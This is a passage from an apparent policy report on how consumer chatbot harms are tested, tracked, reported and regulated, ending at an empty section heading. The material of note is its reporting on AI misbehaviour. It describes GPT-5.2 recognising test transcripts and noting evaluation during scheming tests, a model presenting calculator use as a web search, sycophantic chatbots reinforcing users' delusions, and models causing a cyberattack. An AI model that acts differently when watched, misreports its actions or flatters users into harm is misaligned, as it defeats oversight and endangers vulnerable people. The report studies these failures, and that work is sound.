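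On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to write at most 25 words between steps and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, one of the broader evaluations showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. The 3% applies only to this instruction, and the company gave no such figure for the earlier changes. If it means three percentage points from a baseline of 80%, detecting it would take about 2,800 trials per version by the formula above, so a smaller test could easily have missed it even with suitable tasks.

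Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees could reproduce the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that staff were using different builds from the public and that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's early response. Anthropic eventually credited the people who had sent reports through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples. Such examples give engineers something to run, unlike general complaints that Claude has got worse.

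Anthropic promised to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of evaluations for every change to its system prompt, and more gradually release changes that might reduce quality. Outsiders can check only some of this. One Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced it had removed them.

### When the model recognises the test

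Even an enormous test would mislead if the model behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell from a complete transcript whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. The model classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

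Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In about 27% of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of cases in real use. It never did so in the mathematics and coding tests. The study did not include the tests that matter most for companion apps, in which a simulated user pretends to be lonely or deluded over many turns. These conversations have fewer formal clues than an exam, but the model may still detect that the user's messages sound artificial.

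OpenAI tests unreleased models on real conversations. Researchers take a random sample of recent chats, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model counts the bad replies to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the model is public, the researchers grade its real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast. GPT-5.2 classified the replayed chats as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

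Across several GPT-5 releases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its rate changed substantially. OpenAI's older test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven right. The method did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. It also underestimated by a factor of 21 the rate of one fault, in which the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search.

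A more basic limit for consumer harms is that the method tests one reply at a time, so it would not detect a user's dependence growing over two months. It also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues add that a disaster occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. OpenAI both made the forecasts and checked them, using logs that nobody else can see.

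### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. WildChat is a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public in return for free access to a chatbot. Using 100,000 of these chats, the OpenAI researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Their estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. OpenAI warns that chats people chose to share may not represent more sensitive uses, so the method is probably weakest for the intimate conversations that cause the most concern.

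Outsiders can more easily establish that a model has changed. Some companies' APIs return each word with its probability. These probabilities can shift after an update even when the answer looks the same, so a cheap test needs only a one-word reply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) ran this test every hour for more than four months on 189 services from ten providers and identified 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models that anyone can download, which users might expect to stay the same. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details.

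*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats change detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the model is the same as before or that it is different, and looks for methods an ordinary customer could afford. A parents' group could use such a tracker to decide when to repeat its tests, but not to find out whether the new version is better or worse. A service for developers may also change on different dates from the consumer app.

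Outside evaluators could examine much more if they worked inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could in principle sample consumer conversations and check the forecasts that OpenAI now checks itself. But Amodei's proposal was part of a plan to control the pace of the most advanced AI development, and pledges made for that purpose do not oblige anyone to examine how a chatbot treats lonely users.

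Illinois's SB 315 and California's acts of 2026 write audits into law, so access depends less on a company's goodwill. How much an audit helps ordinary users depends on which harms the law requires the auditor to examine. Laws on frontier AI tend to focus on catastrophes. California's SB 53 of 2025, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An auditor limited to such risks could approve a company whose chatbot confirms the delusions of thousands of people, because each case would be a separate incident below the threshold. To cover everyday harms, a law would have to name them and give the auditor a random sample of real conversations, including those of minors, from the version the public uses. The auditor would also need to return after major updates, since a yearly audit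 could have missed both Claude episodes.

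## Incident reporting to databases and authorities

An incident report begins with something that has already happened to someone, whereas an auditor checks on a schedule for harms named in a law. Whether an incident leads to a correction depends on who finds out, whether they have to report it, and what the recipient can do about it.

### From an event to a decision

In a hypothetical example, a retired electrician in Lyon spends five weeks asking a chatbot whether his neighbours are tampering with his water. The chatbot keeps giving him reasons to think so. He stops drinking from the tap, then drinks very little of anything, and ends up in hospital with failing kidneys.

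A chatbot user fell ill and needed an ambulance. His daughter has read the chats on his tablet. The doctors know how ill he was, but nobody told them about the chatbot. The company has every message and knows which version of the model wrote the replies, but its records end that evening, so he looks to the company like any customer who lost interest.

The daughter may report the incident to the company, a public database or a consumer agency, but she is not required to. A useful report would give the dates, the product and its version, the conversation, the injury and whatever she knows about the cause. The cause is the hardest part to establish, because her father had quarrelled with the neighbours for years and might have stopped drinking without any chatbot. To judge the cause, an investigator would need both his medical history and the company's logs, and a volunteer who edits a database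 has no power to demand them.

The recipient then decides whether to publish the report, pass it on, investigate or file it, and often the report goes no further. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information among the problems that affect every kind of monitoring, and the practitioners they consulted repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents.

### The public databases

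The AI Incident Database is the best-known collection of AI incidents. It is run by a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, and modelled on incident records in aviation and computer security. It covers both harms and near harms. Anyone can submit a report, and the Collaborative encourages people to do so when they are unsure whether an event qualifies. Editors then decide whether to give the report a new incident number or add it to an existing incident. In mid-November 2026 the highest incident number was 1828.

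The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, takes a more automated approach. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a program that starts from a commercial news service covering more than 150,000 articles a day. The service groups articles about the same event, and about 1,000 of these events a day relate to AI. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The models then label the individual articles, and the event is given the most common label. Another model writes the summary and compares it with the ten most similar entries to avoid listing the same event twice.

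The third collection, *How is AI harming us?* from the AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has no reports of its own. It presents 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, classified by a language model according to cause, type of harm and severity. Citing both collections as evidence of a trend therefore counts the same incidents twice.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
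|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public submissions and editors' own research | News articles | AI Incident Database |
| Who decides what to include | Human editors | Language models | Nobody, since it takes over existing entries |
| Size in November 2026 | Numbers up to 1828 | About 19,011 | 1,600 |
| Includes events without harm | Near harms | Hazards | As in its source |

The OECD's total is about ten times that of the AI Incident Database, largely because "hazard" is a wide category. On November 12, 2026, entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a new Israeli cruise missile, the funding of an Indian satellite network and a speech about jobs by a US Federal Reserve governor. None of these had harmed anyone through AI. Two entries from that day both concern smart glasses and suspected cheating in South Korea's tax accountancy exam, so the check for duplicates doesn't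 catch them all.

Some entries do help consumers. One from the same day reports a study in which chatbots sent shoppers to fake or risky shops: Perplexity in 15% of cases, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The monitor labels this an incident because users were exposed to fraud, though the entry doesn't identify anyone who lost money. The finding is really an evaluation result, and would be more useful to an engineer as a flaw report.

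### What gets into the databases

The OECD's monitor would have missed the electrician's case, because no newspaper wrote about him. If a newspaper covered it two years later, after a lawsuit, the monitor would list it as a new incident in the week of the article. The program adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. A long court case could therefore add several incidents to the total without anyone else being harmed.

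The AI Incident Database has a wider reach. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* describes it as relying on public media reports and concludes that the true number of incidents is probably higher. The conclusion is surely right, but the description is a little too narrow. Of the five reports at the top of the database's front page in mid-November, four were notices from the organisations involved, including a Japanese city whose self-driving bus had hit a stone wall and a New York medical college whose researchers had put patients' data into AI tools. Those organisations had chosen, or been obliged, to publish a notice, whereas a family with a sick father usually publishes nothing.

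Human editors can correct for some of the gaps in the news, but this makes the totals depend on what they decide to look for. In *AI Incident Roundup*, the database's lead editor, Atherton (2026), describes how reports of faked election videos in Kosovo led him to search the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country with fewer than two million people, while the group for chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks has 11 from the whole world. In the previous three months, he had added 109 incidents, partly through similar searches in the Balkans. He warns against reading clusters like the one from Kosovo as a measure of how often harm occurs.

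By the summer of 2026 the database credited him with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total. This is an impressive amount of work, but relying so heavily on one person is a weakness, because a change in his interests or working hours could look like a change in the incidents themselves.

At least eight of those 11 chatbot incidents took place, or began, before August 2025. In one, from June 2024, chatbots on Character.AI reportedly exposed an 11-year-old to sexual and violent material. Plotting incidents by the date they entered the database would therefore show a burst of chatbot harm in the middle of 2026, although most of it happened a year earlier. Incident titles often include "reportedly" or "allegedly" because the editors collect claims and do not establish the cause.

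Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. More people were using AI, more journalists were writing about it, and editors were getting better at finding cases. Any of these could raise the count even if each product were becoming safer. The OECD, whose monitor also tracks the volume of AI news, notes that incidents and hazards have received more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That doesn't establish that AI is getting safer, since other AI news may just have grown faster.

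The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and synthetic media, and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. The paper limits its analysis to press attention, which the data can measure.

### How serious was it?

A count of incidents gives a misread name at a graduation ceremony the same weight as a death, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative also grades incidents by severity. To check the grading, its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two human experts on ten incidents. Each expert first worked alone, using the same documents and instructions.

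The study measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is how often one reviewer chose grade i while the other chose grade j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. The weight wᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the grades, so a disagreement of three grades counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. The score is 1 when the reviewers agree perfectly and about 0 when they guess.

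The two experts scored 0.31 on the severity of harm, which means their weighted disagreement was 69% of what chance would have produced. By the usual convention, this is only "fair" agreement. They agreed more, scoring 0.56, when they assigned the incidents to the risk levels of the EU's AI Act. After the researchers improved the instructions, one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the experts' joint verdict at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. But the researchers had tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents, and they plan to repeat the test on others.

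Ten incidents is a small sample, and some of the reports were incomplete. The result still matters outside the database because most incident-reporting laws depend on whether a harm was "serious" or "critical". A company lawyer who has to decide this within a few days will often have less information than the two experts had, and will often work for an employer that would prefer not to report the incident.

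### Complaints to a consumer agency

The electrician's daughter could also complain to an authority. In the United States, the obvious one is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices. It stores complaints in a database called Consumer Sentinel, which police forces and other agencies can search. The public usually can't search it, so most of what is known about chatbot complaints comes from journalists who requested the records under freedom of information law.

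For *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, Gizmodo obtained 93 complaints about ChatGPT from a one-year period. Many were ordinary consumer matters, such as subscriptions that were hard to cancel and fake ChatGPT sites. Some described harm from bad advice, including a puppy that got sick after being fed as ChatGPT suggested and burning skin after following its instructions for cleaning a washing machine. Others described delusions. A person in Virginia reported staying awake for more than 24 hours after ChatGPT had spent weeks telling them stories about assassins and presenting them as real. A mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. She had not complained to OpenAI because she couldn't find a number to call.

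FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes a second request, which produced about 200 complaints about large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic customers were angry about usage limits on plans they had thought were generous. One ChatGPT user reported that the chatbot still had their name and school after they deleted its memory. Several people mourned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced that summer, and one said a psychiatrist had to adjust their medication afterwards. A few complainants had confused xAI with unrelated cryptocurrency services.

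Gizmodo put ChatGPT's users at about 700 million a week, so 93 complaints in a year are almost no guide to how many people were harmed. They do indicate that hardly anyone thinks of complaining to a federal agency when a chatbot frightens them, and that those who do have often failed to reach the company first.

Neither outlet could verify the complaints, because the FTC had removed the names. Some would be hard to assess even with names. One person offered as evidence ChatGPT's own "admission" that it was programmed to deceive, but a chatbot that agrees too readily will agree with such an accusation whether or not it is true. Another complaint, from Washington state, is much easier to check. It gives the date, the length of the session (57 minutes) and the number of exchanges (71) in which ChatGPT first assured the user that they were not hallucinating and later took it back. Journalists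 could not find that conversation from a redacted copy, but OpenAI could probably find it in minutes if the FTC gave it the account name.

The FTC does not answer each complaint. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency uses complaints to direct its investigations and to warn the public about trends, but would not say whether it was using any of these complaints to investigate an AI company. A person in crisis may not realise that a complaint is more likely to inform an investigation than to bring them help.

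When the agency does investigate, it can obtain information that the databases lack. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children. A year later it confirmed a broader investigation of AI companies over risks to consumers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that the agency gave no details and had not said whether it had found any violation. At the time, the recent news was about AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems, so the investigation may have little to do with the mother in Utah.

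Under the Take It Down Act, a platform has 48 hours to remove an intimate image shared without consent, including one made with AI, after it receives a valid request. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs people to a separate website if the platform misses that deadline. The agency then only has to check whether the platform received a request and whether the image was still there two days later. It doesn't have to judge whether the image caused harm or how serious it was, but nobody has found an equally simple test for complaints about conversations with AI products.

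### What the reporting laws require

A person who is harmed may report the incident, but the company has the records, so legislators have begun to require companies to report incidents too. The table compares the main rules. "Frontier" models are the most advanced general-purpose models. Both American frontier laws define them by the amount of computing used in training.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Publication | Start |
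|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | National market surveillance authority | No general duty to publish reports | In practice, December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
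| EU code of practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | No general duty to publish reports | Underlying duty since August 2, 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | January 1, 2026 |
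| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of referrals to crisis services, and the operator's procedures | Once a year | Office of Suicide Prevention | Data on the office's website | Reports from July 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents", much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report | January 1, 2027 |
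| China's rules on human-like AI services | Providers of these services | Major safety risks, in the 2025 draft | No fixed number of days in the draft | The competent authorities | None in the draft | July 15, 2026 |

Article 73 comes closest to the reporting duties that already exist for medical devices. The deadline runs from when the provider learns of the incident, but the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. This last rule would matter a good deal for chatbots. The natural response to a dangerous fault is to change the system prompt the same night, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, and the faulty version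 is then no longer there to examine.

But Article 73 covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. It does not cover ordinary chatbots. The reporting duty was supposed to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, moved the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In practice, this delays the reporting duty too, because a provider can hardly report as the maker of a high-risk system before that category applies.

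The EU's rules for general-purpose models fill part of the gap. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused, but the duty in Article 55 applies whether or not a provider has signed. The Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026.

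Under the code, companies should also look for incidents outside their own logs, such as in police and media reports, social media and incident databases. A company could learn from a single well-documented database entry about a harm that it then has to report, even if the entry has no statistical value.

California's SB 53 has a much higher threshold. Its critical safety incidents fall into four groups:

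- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

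A report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly in plain words and state whether it involved a model used inside the company. Members of the public can also file reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law, so journalists cannot use public records requests to get them, which is how Gizmodo and FedScoop obtained those held by the FTC.

SB 243, from the same state, instead requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to refer them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report how many such referrals they made in the previous year. This figure covers only one response by the product and can mislead. If two apps each have 20,000 users who mention suicide, an app that recognises 90% of them would report 18,000 referrals, while one that recognises 30% would report 6,000.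 A parent comparing the figures would probably choose the second app, even though it misses more of these users.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53 but sets a shorter reporting deadline. China's rules focus on what the provider does during the conversation. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers to have a person take over and contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user threatened suicide. For major safety risks, it also required them to restrict or stop the service, keep the records and report to the authorities. The final text may differ in detail.

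### Three invented events

Three examples illustrate what these definitions mean for consumers, assuming each event happens where the relevant rule applies. The first is the electrician's stay in hospital. In the second, a talking toy explains to a five-year-old how to light a match, and a parent comes in before anything burns. In the third, a man plans an attack with a chatbot's help and kills 60 people.

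| | Delusion and kidney failure | Toy's advice, nobody hurt | Attack with 60 dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 | No, unless the chatbot counts as high-risk | No | No, unless the chatbot counts as high-risk |
| EU duty for general-purpose models | Yes, if the provider suspects a link | No | Yes, if the provider suspects a link |
| California SB 53 | No | No | Only with certain weapons or an autonomous or uncontrolled model |
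| California SB 243 | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No | Much as in California |
| China's rules | Possibly | Possibly | Unclear |

Only the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models clearly covers the electrician's case. Kidney failure counts as serious harm to health, and the duty applies even if the model contributed only indirectly. But the model's provider would first have to hear about the case. If he used a companion app from a small company that rents its model from a large one, his daughter would probably complain to the small company, even though the large one has the duty to report. If the app ran on a small model, no one would have to report the case.

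The yearly count under SB 243 would not include the electrician, because he never mentioned suicide. If he had, and the chatbot had referred him to a crisis line, his case would appear in the published count as a safeguard that worked, with no mention of the five weeks of talk about poisoned water.

None of the AI rules in Europe or the United States requires a report about the toy, because nobody was hurt, but older product law may. Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers and retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury. This duty applies even if nobody has been injured. It is less clear whether something a toy says can count as a defect, since the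 law was written with choking and fire in mind. The maker could argue that the toy worked as designed, and a regulator could reply that the design itself is defective.

Legislators wrote the frontier laws for events like the attack, but whether the developer has to report it depends on the weapon. Sixty deaths are enough for SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, but the definition also requires the model to have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The developer therefore has to report the attack if the man releases a nerve agent that the chatbot taught him to make, but probably not if he uses a truck and a home-made bomb. The law also excludes information that he could have found in much the same form elsewhere.

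The AI Incident Database lists an allegation that ChatGPT helped to plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died, and a report that a pupil used it to plan a stabbing that injured three people at a Finnish school. Neither case would be large enough to meet California's threshold. The EU's reporting duty could cover the Finnish case if the injuries were serious and the provider thought a causal link reasonably likely.

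The laws with the shortest reporting deadlines apply to events that have rarely or never happened, while most of the harms reported to the FTC fall outside them. The sponsors of the frontier AI laws chose this deliberately, because they wanted to catch disasters early without burdening every company that puts a chatbot on a website.

### What had been published by December 2026

As of December 2026, none of these rules had required anyone to publish a report or a total. California's first summary under SB 53 is due in January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information. Referral figures under SB 243 start in July 2027. New York's act had not taken effect, and reports under the EU's code go to the AI Office in confidence. No official count seems to have been published under any of these rules, so it is too early to say whether companies report what they should.

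Companies had meanwhile published accounts of some incidents themselves. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had been responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in September that models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites. These disclosures are more detailed than anything the laws will make public. However, they concern outside organisations that could have reported the incidents themselves. A company takes little risk by not disclosing an incident that affects a user at home, who lacks the standing of such an organisation.

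### Burden, liability and too many reports

Companies object that they would have to report the same event several times. After a nerve-agent attack, a developer might have to report to California within 24 hours if people were still in danger, to New York within 72 hours and to the EU within ten days, each on a different form. The complaint is fair, and a common form would resolve most of it. The OECD is developing a shared reporting framework, through which it also plans to accept reports from sources other than the news.

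Reporting is a heavier burden for small firms, which is why the frontier laws exempt them. But a toymaker with 12 employees can sell 50,000 talking bears, and with toys and companion apps, parents' worries are often about small firms. A lighter reporting duty would suit these firms better than an exemption. After an incident, they could send the conversation and the product version to the model's supplier and to one authority, which would take an afternoon.

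Liability is the harder objection. If a company reports a "reasonable likelihood" that its chatbot caused a man's kidney failure, his lawyer can use that admission against it. A company that expects this may word its reports too cautiously to be useful or, worse, avoid investigating cases where it might find a link. The rules make this easier because they leave the first judgement about cause to the company.

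Aviation has dealt with the same fear. Pilots in the United States can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and a pilot who does so within ten days generally escapes a penalty for an unintentional violation. The system has collected reports for half a century. It transfers only partly to chatbots, because a pilot who reports a near miss was often on board and has good reason to want the fault fixed, while a company may profit from the conversations it would be reporting. Keeping the report out of court but giving the injured person access to the underlying logs would preserve most of the incentive to report and still let that person bring a case. Keeping reports secret from everyone else, as California does, goes further than the objection requires and prevents other companies with the same fault from learning from them.

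Authorities may also receive far more reports than they can read. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a very large chatbot service could have about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to give users false beliefs. If the law required a report on each one and officials spent ten minutes per report, the authority would need nearly 1,600 people to keep up with that one service. Officials would miss individual cases such as the electrician's among so many reports. Companies might even prefer to report everything, since they could later say that they had warned the regulator.

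That is a good argument against reporting every bad conversation individually, but a weaker one against reporting at all, because common faults and serious injuries don't need the same treatment. For common faults, the company could regularly send the authority the rate found in a random sample, along with the sample size and scoring rule, so that the authority could see any rise after an update. Individual reports could then be kept for deaths, hospital stays and serious injuries to which a conversation may have contributed, and for any fault in a children's product that could plausibly lead to one. A company that relied on its own logs would still miss most of these cases, because the logs would show only that a customer like the electrician had stopped writing. The reports would have to start with people like his daughter or his doctors, who would need an address to write to and someone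 obliged to answer.

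## One harm followed through every mechanism

The electrician in Lyon is fictional, but people have reported similar experiences with real chatbots. Mental crisis here means suicidal thoughts, delusions, or a dependence on the chatbot that crowds out other parts of a person's life. This harm is useful for comparing the mechanisms because users, journalists, testers, researchers, companies, courts and regulators have all dealt with it and left dated records.

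### From a lawsuit to a Reddit thread

The first widely known case became public through a lawsuit in 2024, when Megan Garcia sued the companion-app company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports her allegation that Character.AI neither notified a parent nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. According to the lawsuit, he felt he had fallen in love with one of its chatbots.

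PuLSE, the forum-monitoring method, could have raised an alarm about emotional reliance on ChatGPT in October 2024 had it existed then. Delusions came to light less systematically the following spring, when a 27-year-old teacher started a thread on r/ChatGPT called "Chatgpt induced psychosis". Mind Matters quotes Rolling Stone's article of May 4, 2025, in which she said her partner believed the chatbot gave him "the answers to the universe". She had read his chats and found that it talked to him as if he were a messiah. Other people replied with similar stories. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* describes families whose relatives insisted that they had been chosen for sacred missions.

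On May 20, the OECD's incident monitor added an entry titled *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025). The entry draws on the Reddit posts and the Rolling Stone article, so treating the thread, the article and the entry as separate evidence would count the same stories three times.

Many of these accounts came from partners and relatives. Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, an essay by a former patient, helps explain why. The writer thought of ChatGPT as a "dear colleague", looked forward to their nightly discussions, and felt enlightened in the last days before going into hospital. When a user feels like that, any complaint has to come from a relative, who may never have seen the conversation, or from the user after recovering.

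The posts could not show how ill these people had been beforehand, and a thread with that title attracts similar stories. But strangers kept describing much the same pattern. Michigan Public (2026) reports on an online support group whose members had spent hours in rambling conversations with chatbots that continually affirmed them. Many of the stories involve ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, but others involve Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

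### What OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The same month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its test of ChatGPT, including harmful advice it had obtained using an account for a fictional depressed 13-year-old.

Also in August, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that they accuse the company of releasing a defective product and failing to warn of known dangers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It argues that he misused the product, that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. The chat logs in OpenAI's filing are sealed, so the public can't check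 either account against them.

OpenAI made its most specific admission on August 26. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Filters also sometimes let harmful content through because they rated it as less serious than it was. And if someone who had not slept for two nights said they were invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play and encourage them.

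This is strong evidence that the fault was real, because a company facing a lawsuit has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. It also supports the outside testers' decision to hold long conversations. But OpenAI did not say how often its safeguards failed or when it first noticed the problem.

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, OpenAI promised to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and to introduce parental controls within a month.

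### Over a million people a week

On October 27, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users show signs of crisis. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
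|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can appear in more than one row, so the total number of people is less than the three million that the rows add up to. The figures are also inexact. OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the people in crisis, and that these can outnumber the real cases because the real cases are so rare.

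Suppose that 400,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A detection system that finds 80% of them, and wrongly flags only 0.03% of everyone else, would flag 320,000 people correctly and about 240,000 wrongly, for a total of about 560,000, the same as OpenAI's estimate. A system that raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases would also flag 560,000 if the true number were 1.12 million. Without the system's error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the true number is closer to 400,000 or 1.12 million.

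The estimates also don't measure how many of these people ChatGPT harmed. Some were in crisis before they opened the app. ChatGPT may have helped some of them and made others worse, and the percentages don't distinguish between them. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had sought emotional support from AI. Most already had professional care, and the reason they gave most often for using AI was not wanting to burden other people. This suggests that many users bring an existing problem to the chatbot, though the survey selected people who already had one.

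OpenAI could partly answer the question of cause with an A/B test. If 0.07% of the users of one version showed signs of psychosis or mania, a test with about 1.1 million users in each group could detect a rise to 0.08% with another version. The two groups together would make up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's users. A difference would mean that the version had affected either people's condition or how much of it they revealed. The test could not show whether they would have been better off without any chatbot.

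OpenAI also estimated that the October version of GPT-5 broke the company's guidelines for these conversations 65% to 80% less often than the August version. On a set of hard conversations about mental health, the October version followed the guidelines in 92% of cases and the August version in 27%. In August, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. That claim and the 27% figure can both be true, because a relative improvement doesn't measure how good the product is.

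OpenAI chose those test conversations because they were difficult, so the August version's 73% failure rate on them was not its failure rate in ordinary use. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed in only 71% to 77% of cases, which limits how precisely any such test can measure whether an answer is good. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

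OpenAI has since tried to help its models take earlier messages into account. In 2026, it described safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs forward to later conversations, and reported that they improved safe responses in its suicide and self-harm tests by 39%. It also said it was developing evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. Outsiders had already run long conversations with human testers and simulated users.

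### What the transcripts contain

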